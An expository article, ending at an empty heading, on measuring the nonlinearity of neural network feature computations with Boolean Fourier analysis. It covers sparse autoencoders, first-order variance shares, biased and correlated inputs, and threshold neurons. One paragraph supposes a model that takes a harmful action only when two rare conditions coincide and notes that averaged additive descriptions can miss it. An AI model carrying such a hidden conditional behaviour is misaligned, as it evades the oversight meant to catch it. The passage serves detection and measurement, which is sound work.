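# Measuring how nonlinear a neural network's feature computations are with Boolean function analysis

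## Features, Boolean functions and the Fourier expansion

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent and how each layer computes them from the layer before. They usually describe a network in terms of features, which are recognisable properties of the input, such as a wheel, a curved edge or a word in French, that show up in the activations. Boolean function analysis is the mathematical study of functions whose inputs take only two values each, such as on and off. Since a feature is roughly either present or absent, researchers can use this mathematics to measure how much of a later feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones, and how much depends on which combinations of them occur together.

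One example of a feature is the car detector that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *Zoom In*, a neuron in a middle-to-late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Wheels alone might produce half the full response, so that the evidence adds up, or they might produce none, so that the neuron responds only when both are present. This difference affects how many values are needed to describe the neuron. If the evidence adds up, one weight per input and a constant describe it completely. Otherwise, the description may need a separate value for every combination of inputs, which for 20 on/off inputs means 1,048,576 values instead of 21.

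Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 contains circuits for AND, OR and XOR (one or the other but not both) over high-level visual features, but they describe these circuits only qualitatively. In the circuit for dog heads, for instance, a pathway for heads facing left and a pathway for heads facing right inhibit each other before a later neuron unites them, which gives the circuit "some XOR like properties". We can't tell from the weights and pictures how close the circuit is to XOR, but we can answer that question numerically with the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function.

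### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, or a linear combination of its neurons, that represents a recognisable property of the input. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron, as with the car detector. They described the claim that networks consist of such features as speculative and noted that the research community was divided over it. Their best-supported case was a family of curve detectors, for which they gathered seven lines of evidence. For the last, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and got a detector that behaved much like the original. Boolean analysis simplifies features by treating each one as either on or off.

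Neurons often don't correspond to single properties. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which means that the network holds more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, although only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so a strong dog signal slightly affects any reading of the car direction. The interference does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Networks may also compute new features in superposition, as well as store existing ones.

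To unpack such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it maps an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$ and back again:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

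Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\mathbf{f}$ has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and penalises the use of many features at once. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, but the features are not a weighted sum of the activations, because of $\sigma$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no training objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the car example, a dictionary trained on images where wheels and windows always appear together could return a single "wheels and windows" feature, which would hide how the network combines the two.

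A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns one set of features for several layers. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) motivate it with a hypothetical network that computes feature 3 as the "and" of features 1 and 2 over a couple of layers, after which all three persist. Separate SAEs for each layer would list 13 features, and most of the connections between them would show only that a feature persists. An ideal crosscoder would have only three. This helps when measuring interactions, because duplicates of one feature would otherwise look like separate inputs.

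### From activations to a Boolean function

A Boolean function takes *n* two-valued inputs, and its output is either two-valued or a real number. There are two common ways to get a Boolean function from a network whose activations are real numbers.

One way to treat features as Boolean variables is to pick a cutoff for each feature and count it as on when its activation exceeds the cutoff. The other is to hold a single input fixed and delete different combinations of features from it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, point out that a Boolean function represents this deletion experiment without approximation, because *n* features, each kept or removed, give exactly $2^n$ outcomes, and the function records them all. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*,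 use the same construction, multiplying the input by a mask of zeros and ones. Both papers delete pieces of the model's input, such as words or parts of an image, but the construction works equally well for SAE features inside the network.

Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how an additive description can fail. A medical system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 of them to three positive test results. If the last result is removed, the explanation predicts 2 units, but the network might well output 3. The difference arises because the contributions of the three results depend on one another.

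*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) goes further and treats every variable in a network as Boolean, because a computer stores them all as strings of bits. This is true and useful for the paper's theorems, but it is less useful for studying features such as wheels and windows. The bits of a floating-point number are not features, and a simple function of the features may be a complicated function of the bits.

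### Deriving the expansion

Write $+1$ for an input that is on and $-1$ for one that is off. O'Donnell (2021), in the standard textbook on the subject, starts from a polynomial that picks out a single setting $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of the inputs:

$$1_a(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1 + a_i x_i}{2}.$$

It equals 1 when $x = a$ and 0 everywhere else, because one mismatch is enough to make a factor zero. Multiply each of these polynomials by the value $f(a)$, add them all up, and the result agrees with $f$ on every setting. Now multiply out the brackets. No variable ever appears squared, since $x_i^2 = 1$, so what remains is a weighted sum of products with one product for each subset $S$ of the inputs:

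$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x).$$

Here $\chi_S(x)$ stands for the product of the inputs in $S$, such as $x_1x_3$ when $S$ contains inputs 1 and 3. The whole sum is the Fourier expansion of $f$, and the numbers $\hat f(S)$ are its Fourier coefficients. The product over the empty set is 1, so the term for $S = \emptyset$ is a constant. A term's interaction order is the number of inputs in $S$. Order 1 terms are effects of individual inputs, order 2 terms are effects of pairs, and so on up to order $n$.

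Probability has not come in yet. Suppose now that each input is an independent fair coin flip, so that all $2^n$ settings are equally likely. (Real features do not behave like this, and other input distributions change the numbers.) Multiply two of the products, $\chi_S$ and $\chi_T$. Any input in both subsets appears squared and drops out, which leaves the product of the inputs that belong to exactly one of them. Independence makes the average of that product equal to the product of the averages, and each average is zero. So

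$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S \chi_T] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The products are therefore orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. There are $2^n$ of them, and the space of functions has $2^n$ dimensions, so the expansion is also unique.

Orthogonality gives the coefficients at once. Multiply both sides of the expansion by $\chi_S$, take the average, and every term but one vanishes:

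$$\hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)].$$

For a single input this is half the gap between the average output with the input on and the average output with it off. For a function of two inputs, the pair coefficient is

$$\hat f(\{1,2\}) = \tfrac14\Big( \big[f(+,+) - f(+,-)\big] - \big[f(-,+) - f(-,-)\big] \Big).$$

The left bracket is the effect of windows when wheels are present, and the right bracket is the effect of windows when wheels are absent. The pair coefficient is zero exactly when these two effects are equal, meaning that the evidence from windows and wheels combines additively.

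Squaring the expansion and averaging gives Parseval's identity, since the cross terms again vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2.$$

The coefficient on the empty set is the mean of $f$. Subtracting its square from both sides leaves the variance, which is thus the sum of the squared coefficients on all non-empty subsets. That makes it possible to divide the variance among the orders without overlap. Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024), in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, write the share of order *k* as

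$$c_k = \frac{\sum_{|S| = k} \hat f(S)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

and these shares add up to 1. The first-order share is $c_1$.

It has a second interpretation that is probably more familiar. Let $g$ be any function of the form $a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$, and apply Parseval's identity to $f - g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \sum_{|S| \le 1} \big(\hat f(S) - \hat g(S)\big)^2 + \sum_{|S| > 1} \hat f(S)^2.$$

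The choice of $g$ affects only the sum over orders 0 and 1, which is smallest when $g$ and $f$ have the same coefficients at those orders. So the best additive approximation to $f$, in the least-squares sense, is its expansion without the higher-order terms. The first-order share is the fraction of variance that this approximation explains, which is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression. A function is near-linear when this share is close to 1. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses the complement, the fraction of variance left unexplained, in experiments that remove random subsets of SAE features.

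Zhang and colleagues use a cruder measure of nonlinearity, the function's degree, which is the highest order with a non-zero coefficient. Degree doesn't depend on how large that coefficient is. For example, a sum of ten inputs with weight 1 each has degree 1. Adding a tenth-order term with coefficient 0.001 raises the degree to 10 but lowers the first-order share by only about one part in ten million. In a trained network, hardly any coefficient is exactly zero, so the share is more informative. Demyanenko and colleagues use a measure between the two, the average order weighted by the shares, $\sum_k k\,c_k$.

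### The two-input AND

Let wheels be $x_1$ and windows $x_2$, and suppose that the car feature is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The polynomial that picks out the setting (on, on) is already the whole function:

$$\text{AND}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{1+x_1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+x_2}{2} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_1x_2.$$

The averaging formula gives the same answer. AND equals 1 on only one of the four input settings, where all four products equal $+1$, so every coefficient is 1/4. Jin and colleagues put minus signs on the two individual terms because they code "on" as $-1$, which does not change the sizes of the coefficients.

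The mean is 1/4 and the variance is $1/4 - 1/16 = 3/16$. Each of the three non-constant terms contributes 1/16 to the variance. Two of them are individual effects and one is the pair, so the first-order share is two thirds. O'Donnell's version of the same example codes the output as $\pm1$ instead of 0/1, which doubles the size of the non-constant coefficients but does not change the shares.

Two thirds is high for AND, which most people would give as the standard example of a function that requires both inputs to be true. The table compares AND with a car feature that adds its evidence and with the best additive approximation to AND.

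| Wheels | Windows | Additive car feature | AND | Best additive approximation to AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| on | off | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| off | on | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

The additive feature has the expansion $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14x_1 + \tfrac14x_2$, with the same coefficients on $x_1$ and $x_2$ as AND. An experimenter who measured only the average rise in output from switching on wheels, and likewise windows, would get 1/2 for each in both cases (twice the coefficients) and could not tell the two mechanisms apart. Distinguishing them requires the pair term or, equivalently, the variance that the individual effects don't explain. The linear approximation to AND is off by 1/4 on every row and gives a negative response to an image with neither wheels nor windows, but counting its values above 1/2 as "car" recovers AND exactly.

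### Three meanings of "linear"

That last observation causes a lot of confusion because people call a function linear in at least three senses, and AND is linear in only one of them.

For the first-order share, "linear" means a weighted sum over the real numbers, $a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$, with no further function applied to the result. Strictly speaking, the constant makes such a function affine, but interpretability researchers rarely insist on the distinction. The only functions with an on/off output that are linear in this sense are constants and functions that copy or negate one input. If two weights were non-zero, switching either input from its lower-output setting to its higher-output setting would have to raise a 0/1 output by exactly 1. Switching both would then raise it by 2, which is impossible. So a car feature can add the evidence from wheels and windows only if its output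 is graded.

In coding theory and much of computer science, "linear" refers to sums modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. O'Donnell defines a linear function in this setting as one with $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ and shows that these functions are exactly the parities. A parity is 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some fixed subset are on, so XOR is the parity of two inputs. In the $\pm1$ coding, the parity of a subset $S$ is the single product $\chi_S$, up to sign, so all of its variance is at order $|S|$. A parity of 100 inputs is therefore linear modulo 2 but has a first-order share of zero. The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld linearity test, which checks the equation above at randomly chosen points, always accepts this parity and accepts the two-input AND with probability 5/8. We therefore can't use a high score on this test to judge whether a network adds up its evidence.

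A linear threshold function, or threshold function for short, outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value, and 0 otherwise. Geometrically, a flat surface separates the input settings with output 1 from those with output 0. AND, OR and majority vote are all threshold functions, but XOR is not. For example, if wheels and windows are each coded as 0 or 1, their sum reaches 2 only when both are on, which gives AND, and reaches 1 when at least one is on, which gives OR. The weights are never unique, because the surface can tilt slightly without any setting changing sides.

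A neuron in InceptionV1 comes close to this last sense. Olah and colleagues describe each neuron as a linear combination of neurons in the previous layer followed by a ReLU, which cuts off everything below zero but, unlike a threshold function, passes on the size of any positive sum. A neuron with positive weights from wheel and window neurons could therefore be adding its inputs or computing their AND. The position of the cutoff determines which it does and how far the first-order share falls below 1.

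### What treating activations as on or off costs

An SAE gives each feature a strength, and a cutoff keeps only whether that strength is above some level. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of losing the rest by training sparse coders on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. Some were ordinary, and others had every feature strength restricted to 0 or 1. Most were transcoders, which have the architecture of an SAE but predict a layer's output from its input. The binary versions reconstructed less accurately and worsened the model's next-word predictions more when they replaced the original layer.

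The binary features were easier to describe. Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each feature and then use it to guess where the feature was active, and on a plain average the binary features scored higher. Part of the reason is that many ordinary features make sense only at high strength. One responds to documentation strings in Python code across the top 70% of its range, and to a mix of things below that. But the gain disappeared when features were weighted by how often they are active. The binary coder had some features that were on for more than half of all tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and that nobody could interpret, whereas no ordinary feature was on for more than a tenth of them. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information formerly held in weak activations had moved into these features. If so, the strengths contain information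 the network uses, and a cutoff imposed after training could well lose more of it, because the dictionary can no longer adjust.

The choice of cutoff also matters because a feature's strength has no fixed scale. Doubling a feature's direction vector and halving its strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a strength of 1 need not mean the same thing in two dictionaries, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes. Some designs include their own cutoff. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists one such variant, the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature. The TopK design instead keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Whether wheels count as on then depends on what else is in the image, so the design itself violates the independence that the Fourier formulas assume.

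Worse, a cutoff on the output can create interactions that the network does not have. Suppose the car response is the strength of wheels plus the strength of windows, and each has strength 0.7 when present. A cutoff of 1 turns this sum into an AND, and a cutoff of 0.5 turns it into an OR. It is therefore safer to keep the output real-valued and restrict only the inputs to two states.

Deletion experiments do that and also avoid cutoffs on the input features, since each feature either keeps its strength or drops to zero. Each result holds for only one input, and researchers still have to choose which combinations to try. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* gives all subsets equal weight in its main analysis, which removes half of the selected features on average. But in ordinary text or images only a few features of a large dictionary are on at a time, and the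 two-thirds figure for AND holds only when the inputs are fair coin flips.

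## Four small gates under two input distributions

The first-order share for AND is 67% when wheels and windows each appear in half of all images, independently of each other. If each appears in only one image in a hundred, the share falls to 2%, although the gate is the same. XOR's share rises from 0% to 98%. Computing these new shares requires a Fourier expansion for inputs that are on with a probability $p$ other than one half.

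### The expansion for biased inputs

It is easier here to code an input as $x_i = 1$ when it is on and $x_i = 0$ when it is off. Suppose each input is on with probability $p$, independently of the others. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\varphi(x_i) = \frac{x_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The result has mean 0 and mean square 1. At $p = 1/2$ it is $+1$ for on and $-1$ for off, as in the earlier coding. At $p = 0.01$ it is 9.95 for on and $-0.10$ for off. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) multiplies these same functions together to get one product $\varphi_S$ for each subset $S$ of the inputs. These products are orthonormal for the same reason as in the fair-coin case.

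The variance therefore decomposes as before, except that the best additive fit now weights each input setting by how often it occurs. O'Donnell warns that the product of two basis functions is in general no longer a basis function, since $\varphi^2$ is not 1.

O'Donnell also gives a shortcut for finding the coefficients. Write $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, substitute $x_i = p + \sigma\varphi_i$ into the ordinary formula for the gate, and multiply out. For AND, which is just $x_1x_2$, this gives

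$$\text{AND} = p^2 + p\sigma\varphi_1 + p\sigma\varphi_2 + \sigma^2\varphi_1\varphi_2.$$

The two individual terms carry a variance of $2p^2\sigma^2$ and the pair carries $\sigma^4$, so the first-order share is

$$\frac{2p^2\sigma^2}{2p^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

OR is AND with on and off exchanged, so its share is the same formula with $1-p$ in place of $p$. XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Its individual coefficients are $(1-2p)\sigma$ and its pair coefficient is $-2\sigma^2$, which makes the share

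$$\frac{(1-2p)^2}{(1-2p)^2 + 2p(1-p)}.$$

For the majority of three it is quicker to use a theorem from *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. The coefficient on a set of $k$ inputs equals $[p(1-p)]^{k/2}$ times an average difference. For one input, this is the average change in the output when the input switches on. For two, it is the average amount by which switching on one input alters the effect of the other, and so on. Switching on one input changes the majority only if exactly one of the other two is on, which has probability $2p(1-p)$. The difference for a pair is $+1$ when the third input is off and $-1$ when it is on, so it averages $1-2p$. For all three inputs together it is $-2$. Squaring and adding gives a first-order share of

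$$\frac{12\,p(1-p)}{3 + 4\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 1/2$ this is 75%, which agrees with the coefficients that O'Donnell lists in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* for the $\pm1$ coding: $1/2$ on each input and $-1/2$ on the product of all three.

### The gates compared

| Gate | First-order share, p = 1/2 | First-order share, p = 0.01 | Rows that differ from the nearest function linear modulo 2 | Threshold function? | Smallest worst-case error of an additive fit |
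|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 67% | 2.0% | 1 of 4 | yes | 1/4 |
| OR | 67% | 99.5% | 1 of 4 | yes | 1/4 |
| XOR | 0% | 98.0% | 0 of 4 | no | 1/2 |
| Majority of three | 75% | 3.9% | 2 of 8 | yes | 1/4 |

The large swings occur because rare features almost never coincide. With $p = 0.01$, out of 10,000 images about 9,801 have neither wheels nor windows, 198 have exactly one of them, and one has both. OR and XOR equal the sum $x_1 + x_2$ on all but that last image. The best additive fit to XOR is almost exactly $0.98(x_1 + x_2)$. It predicts 1.96 instead of 0 when both inputs are on, but this happens so rarely that the fit misses only 2% of the variance. AND is zero on every image except the one with both features. The best additive fit to AND predicts 0.02 instead of 1 on that image, so it misses nearly all of the gate's variance. The majority of three is also 1 only when at least two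 inputs are on, and pairs carry 95% of its variance.

The same theorem explains the general pattern. A squared coefficient on $k$ inputs contains the factor $[p(1-p)]^k$, so at $p = 0.01$ each extra input shrinks that factor roughly 100-fold. As $p$ goes to zero, the first-order share of a function goes to 1 if switching on some single input alone changes the output, and to 0 if changing the output takes two or more inputs. AND and XOR both have a first-order share of 40% at $p = 1/4$, and for smaller $p$ XOR is closer to linear than AND.

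How rarely inputs must be on for a gate to be nearly linear depends on how many inputs it has. A parity of 100 inputs, each on 1% of the time, has one input on on average, so two or more are on fairly often. Its first-order share is only 7%, compared with 98% for the parity of two.

### The measures that do not depend on p

Cryptographers define a Boolean function's nonlinearity as the number of truth-table rows in which it differs from the closest affine function modulo 2, which can be a parity, a negated parity or a constant (Cusick, 2017, *Simpler proof for nonlinearity of majority function*). Cipher designers want high nonlinearity because affine functions approximate a highly nonlinear function badly (*Learning Nonlinearity of Boolean Functions*, 2025). XOR has nonlinearity zero because it is itself a parity.

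AND scores 1. Cusick gives a lemma that if a function is on in at most a quarter of its rows, its nonlinearity is the number of rows where it is on, and AND is on in one row of four. The upper bound for $n$ inputs is $2^{n-1} - 2^{n/2-1}$, which is 1 for two inputs, so AND is as nonlinear in the cryptographic sense as a two-input gate can be. *Monotone but Exciting* (2026) uses the standard name, bent, for functions that reach this bound. The majority of three scores 2. One of its nearest affine functions copies a single input, and this differs from the majority in the two rows out of eight where the other two inputs both have the opposite value.

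In Fourier terms, the nonlinearity depends on the largest single coefficient, whatever its order. If $g$ is the function with its output coded as $\pm1$, the fraction of differing rows is

$$\tfrac12\Big(1 - \max_S |\hat g(S)|\Big),$$

with the coefficients taken at $p = 1/2$. The first-order share adds up the squares at order 1 instead, and the two can disagree badly. An AND of 20 inputs differs from the constant 0 in one row out of 1,048,576, so cryptographers would consider it almost affine. Yet under fair coin flips its first-order share is 0.002%.

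Whether a gate is a threshold function does not depend on $p$ either, as long as every combination of inputs can occur. OR is a threshold function and XOR is not, yet they agree on 99.99% of inputs when $p = 0.01$. A neuron that computes OR could therefore be mistaken for one that computes XOR in any ordinary sample.

The last column of the table concerns the error on the worst row instead of the average error. An additive function of two inputs has no pair term, so its value at (on, on), minus its values at (on, off) and (off, on), plus its value at (off, off), is zero. For XOR this sum is $-2$, so the absolute errors of an additive fit on the four rows must total at least 2, and at least one must be 1/2 or more. The sum is 1 for AND and $-1$ for OR, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more. The analogous sum over eight rows also gives 1/4 for the majority of three.

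### Choosing a distribution

To call a computation "near-linear" thus means nothing until someone names the input distribution. There are three serious candidates.

Natural data is the obvious choice for anyone who wants a short description that predicts the network well on its usual inputs. An OR of two rare features then counts as a sum, which seems right because treating it as one will rarely cause errors. But nobody knows the distribution of natural data, and Demyanenko and colleagues point out that computing the average interaction order on real images would require resampling one pixel from its distribution given all the others. They use independent fair bits as a proxy and found that the average interaction order measured this way peaks at the same network size as the error on new data, so an unrealistic distribution can still be informative about a network.

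Experiments that remove SAE features mainly use uniform subsets, which make the inputs independent and the expansion exactly orthogonal. The experimenter can also pick a different $p$, as Jin and colleagues do when they average a classifier over random masks that keep each input feature with a set probability. But these experiments usually start from features that are already active on one prompt. If a network computes the AND of two rare features, a removal experiment on a prompt that contains both will give a linear share of 67%, while a regression on natural data will give 2%. Both figures are correct, but they differ because both features are on in a quarter of the experiment's trials and in only one of 10,000 natural examples.

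The third option is to choose inputs for their consequences. Suppose a model takes some harmful action only when two rare conditions coincide. An additive description with an $R^2$ of 98% or more on natural data could miss this completely if the rest of the model's behaviour supplies most of the variance. It makes sense here to give the joint event extra weight or to measure the worst-case error. But the weights depend on someone's judgement about what matters, and the worst case may be a combination of features that no real input could produce. For a safety question we would still want one of these measures alongside the natural-data figure, because an average over natural data weights each failure by how often it occurs.

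### Correlated features

Wheels and windows are a poor example of independent features, since cars have both. If each feature is still on in 1% of images, but half of the images with wheels also have windows, then both are on in 0.5% of images. If the features were independent, both would be on in only 0.01%.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, construct a basis for this situation by dividing each parity by the probability of the setting it is evaluated on. For two inputs, the pair function is $\pm1$ divided by $4p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the setting $x$. When we average its product with any function of one input, the probabilities cancel and the positive and negative terms add to zero. The pair function is therefore uncorrelated with every additive function. Projecting $f$ onto it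 gives the variance that no additive fit can explain:

$$\frac{(f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00})^2}{1/p_{11} + 1/p_{10} + 1/p_{01} + 1/p_{00}}.$$

Here $f_{10}$ is the output with only the first input on, and $p_{10}$ is the probability of that setting. With the numbers above, the best additive fit explains 67% of the variance of AND, 89% for OR and 33% for XOR. Each feature is as rare as before, so the correlation alone accounts for the rise from 2% for AND and the fall from 98% for XOR. These shares therefore can't be predicted just from how often each feature fires.

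Correlation also makes it hard to divide the credit between features. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$. About a third of its variance now comes from the covariance of wheels and windows, and can't be assigned to either feature alone. The average output is 1.49 higher with wheels on than with wheels off, although wheels contribute only 1, because windows tend to be on when wheels are. If we estimate both effects this way and call the remainder an interaction, we get a negative interaction in a function that has none. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) works through the same problem for a weighted sum of two correlated Gaussian variables. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that conditional averages give the correct components for every function only when the inputs are independent.

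The usual replacement is the functional ANOVA for dependent inputs, also known as the Hoeffding decomposition. It writes $f$ as a sum of one component per subset of inputs, as before, but only requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. The wheels component may correlate with the windows component, but the component for the pair can't correlate with either. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* assigns each subset the variance of its own component plus a separate term for its covariance with other components.

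For two features, this still separates order 1 from order 2. With a third feature, such as headlights, the separation fails because the pair component of wheels and windows may correlate with headlights. The variances at each order then no longer add up to the total, and deleting the higher components no longer leaves the best additive fit. The $R^2$ of a directly fitted additive regression remains well defined for any distribution, so it is safer to report as a first-order share.

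Ferrere and colleagues note that even the components are unique only if every combination of features has some chance of occurring. If the dictionary also contains a car feature that is on exactly when wheels and windows both are, the AND of wheels and windows can be written as an interaction of order 2 or as a single feature of order 1, and both descriptions fit any amount of data equally well. Real samples make the problem worse, since 20 features have over a million combinations and most datasets contain only a few of them. Ferrere and colleagues deal with this by limiting the order and adding a penalty that favours few and small coefficients. They call this a heuristic and leave open which decomposition is right.

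They tested it on models trained on six datasets, with inputs converted to on/off features. For a random forest that classifies mushrooms from 116 such features, order 1 alone reproduced essentially all the variation in the model's output. For a neural network trained on measurements of green fluorescent protein variants, order 1 reproduced 72%. For another, trained on variants of the protein GB1, orders 1 and 2 together reproduced only 66%. The penalty may account for part of the gap, but these figures do come from trained networks on the data they were meant for.

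An on/off analysis discards how strongly each SAE feature activates. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit basis for continuous inputs whose joint density stays above some positive level throughout a bounded box. SAE features don't meet this condition, because each is exactly zero most of the time. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) takes a more practical approach to continuous scores for how well an image matches a concept. It estimates the components from a data sample with ensembles of decision trees.

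The alternative is to break the correlations by switching features on and off independently. This restores the orthogonal expansion, but *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) warns that it also evaluates the model in regions with little or no data. A network trained on very few examples of wheels without windows may respond to them in a way unrelated to how it recognises cars.

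## What one threshold neuron can compute

The gates above have two or three inputs, whereas a neuron in a trained network may have thousands. A threshold function is a simple model of such a neuron, with a two-valued output instead of a graded one. With the inputs and the output both written as $\pm1$, it is

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n - \theta).$$

The inputs in this section are fair coin flips unless stated otherwise. Since the output is always $\pm1$, the squared Fourier coefficients add up to 1 by Parseval's identity.

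### Chow's theorem

A function of $n$ inputs has $2^n$ Fourier coefficients, but $n+1$ of them are enough to identify a threshold function. These are the constant and the $n$ order-1 coefficients, known as the Chow parameters. Chao-Kong Chow proved in 1961 that no other function with a two-valued output has the same Chow parameters as a given threshold function.

The proof is short. Let $\ell(x)$ be the expression inside the sgn, with $\theta$ shifted slightly if necessary so that $\ell$ is never zero. Since $f$ always has the same sign as $\ell$, the product $f\ell$ equals $|\ell|$ on every setting of the inputs. Any other $\pm1$ function $g$ gives $-|\ell|$ wherever it differs from $f$, so the average of $g\ell$ is strictly smaller. But $\ell$ has no terms above order 1, so these averages depend only on the Chow parameters:

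$$\mathbb{E}[f\ell] = -\theta\hat f(\emptyset) + \sum_i w_i \hat f(\{i\}).$$

If $g$ had the same Chow parameters as $f$, the two averages would be equal, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for any input distribution in which every input setting can occur, if we replace the Chow parameters with the averages of $f$ and of each $f x_i$ under that distribution. So AND remains identifiable from these averages when its inputs become rare, even though its first-order share falls from 67% to 2%. The theorem requires a two-valued output, because the best additive approximation to AND has the same Chow parameters but takes intermediate values.

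Chow's theorem also limits how many threshold functions there are. Each of the $n+1$ Chow parameters can take only $2^n+1$ values, so there are at most $(2^n+1)^{n+1}$ threshold functions of $n$ inputs. For ten inputs this bound is about $2^{110}$, out of $2^{1024}$ Boolean functions.

### How much of the spectrum is first-order

A second classical theorem concerns the size of the Chow parameters. For every threshold function, the squares of the constant and the order-1 coefficients add up to at least 1/2. Call this sum $W$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

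$$\mathbb{E}|\ell| = \mathbb{E}[f\ell] \le \sqrt{W}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]}.$$

By Khintchine's inequality, the average absolute value of a weighted sum of random signs is at least $1/\sqrt2$ times its root mean square. The inequality applies to $\ell$ if we treat $\theta$ as the weight on one extra random sign, and it implies $W \ge 1/2$. *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound on the Degree-1 Fourier Weight for Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) raises this lower bound.

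It is tempting to conclude that a threshold neuron is always at least half linear, but this is wrong because $W$ includes the constant. González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026), in *Further Evidence Towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence Conjecture*, list the coefficients for an AND of $n$ inputs. Every coefficient except the constant has size $1/2^{n-1}$. There are $2^n - 1$ of these, and $n$ of them have order 1, so the first-order share of the variance is

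$$\frac{n}{2^n-1}.$$

This is two thirds for two inputs and about 1% for ten. The ten-input AND still satisfies the theorem easily, because it is off for all but one of the 1,024 input settings, so its constant term alone has a squared weight of 0.996.

The table shows what happens between these extremes when a neuron has ten equal weights and we move its cutoff.

| Inputs that must be on, out of 10 | Settings with output on | Constant plus order-1 weight | First-order share of variance |
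|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.7% | 67% | 64% |
| 7 | 17.2% | 70% | 47% |
| 8 | 5.5% | 84% | 24% |
| 9 | 1.1% | 96% | 7% |
| 10 (AND) | 0.1% | 99.6% | 1% |

As the cutoff rises, the weight in the theorem increases and the first-order share decreases. A neuron that rarely fires can therefore be far from additive even though its weighted sum is ordinary.

Majority, by contrast, has its cutoff in the middle. For $n = 2k+1$ inputs, one input decides the result exactly when the other $2k$ split evenly. The probability of this is $\binom{2k}{k}/2^{2k}$, which is also the size of each first-order coefficient. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) shows that this number is at most $1/\sqrt n$, and by Stirling's formula it is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. Squaring it and multiplying by $n$ gives a first-order share that falls from 75% at three inputs to 67% at 11 and 64% at 101, and tends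 to $2/\pi$, or 63.7%. Since the constant is zero for majority, no lower bound on $W$ that holds for all threshold functions can exceed $2/\pi$.

So a computation can have a low first-order share and still be easy to describe. An additive formula leaves 99% of the variance of the ten-input AND unexplained, but ten weights and a cutoff describe it completely.

### Influence and average sensitivity

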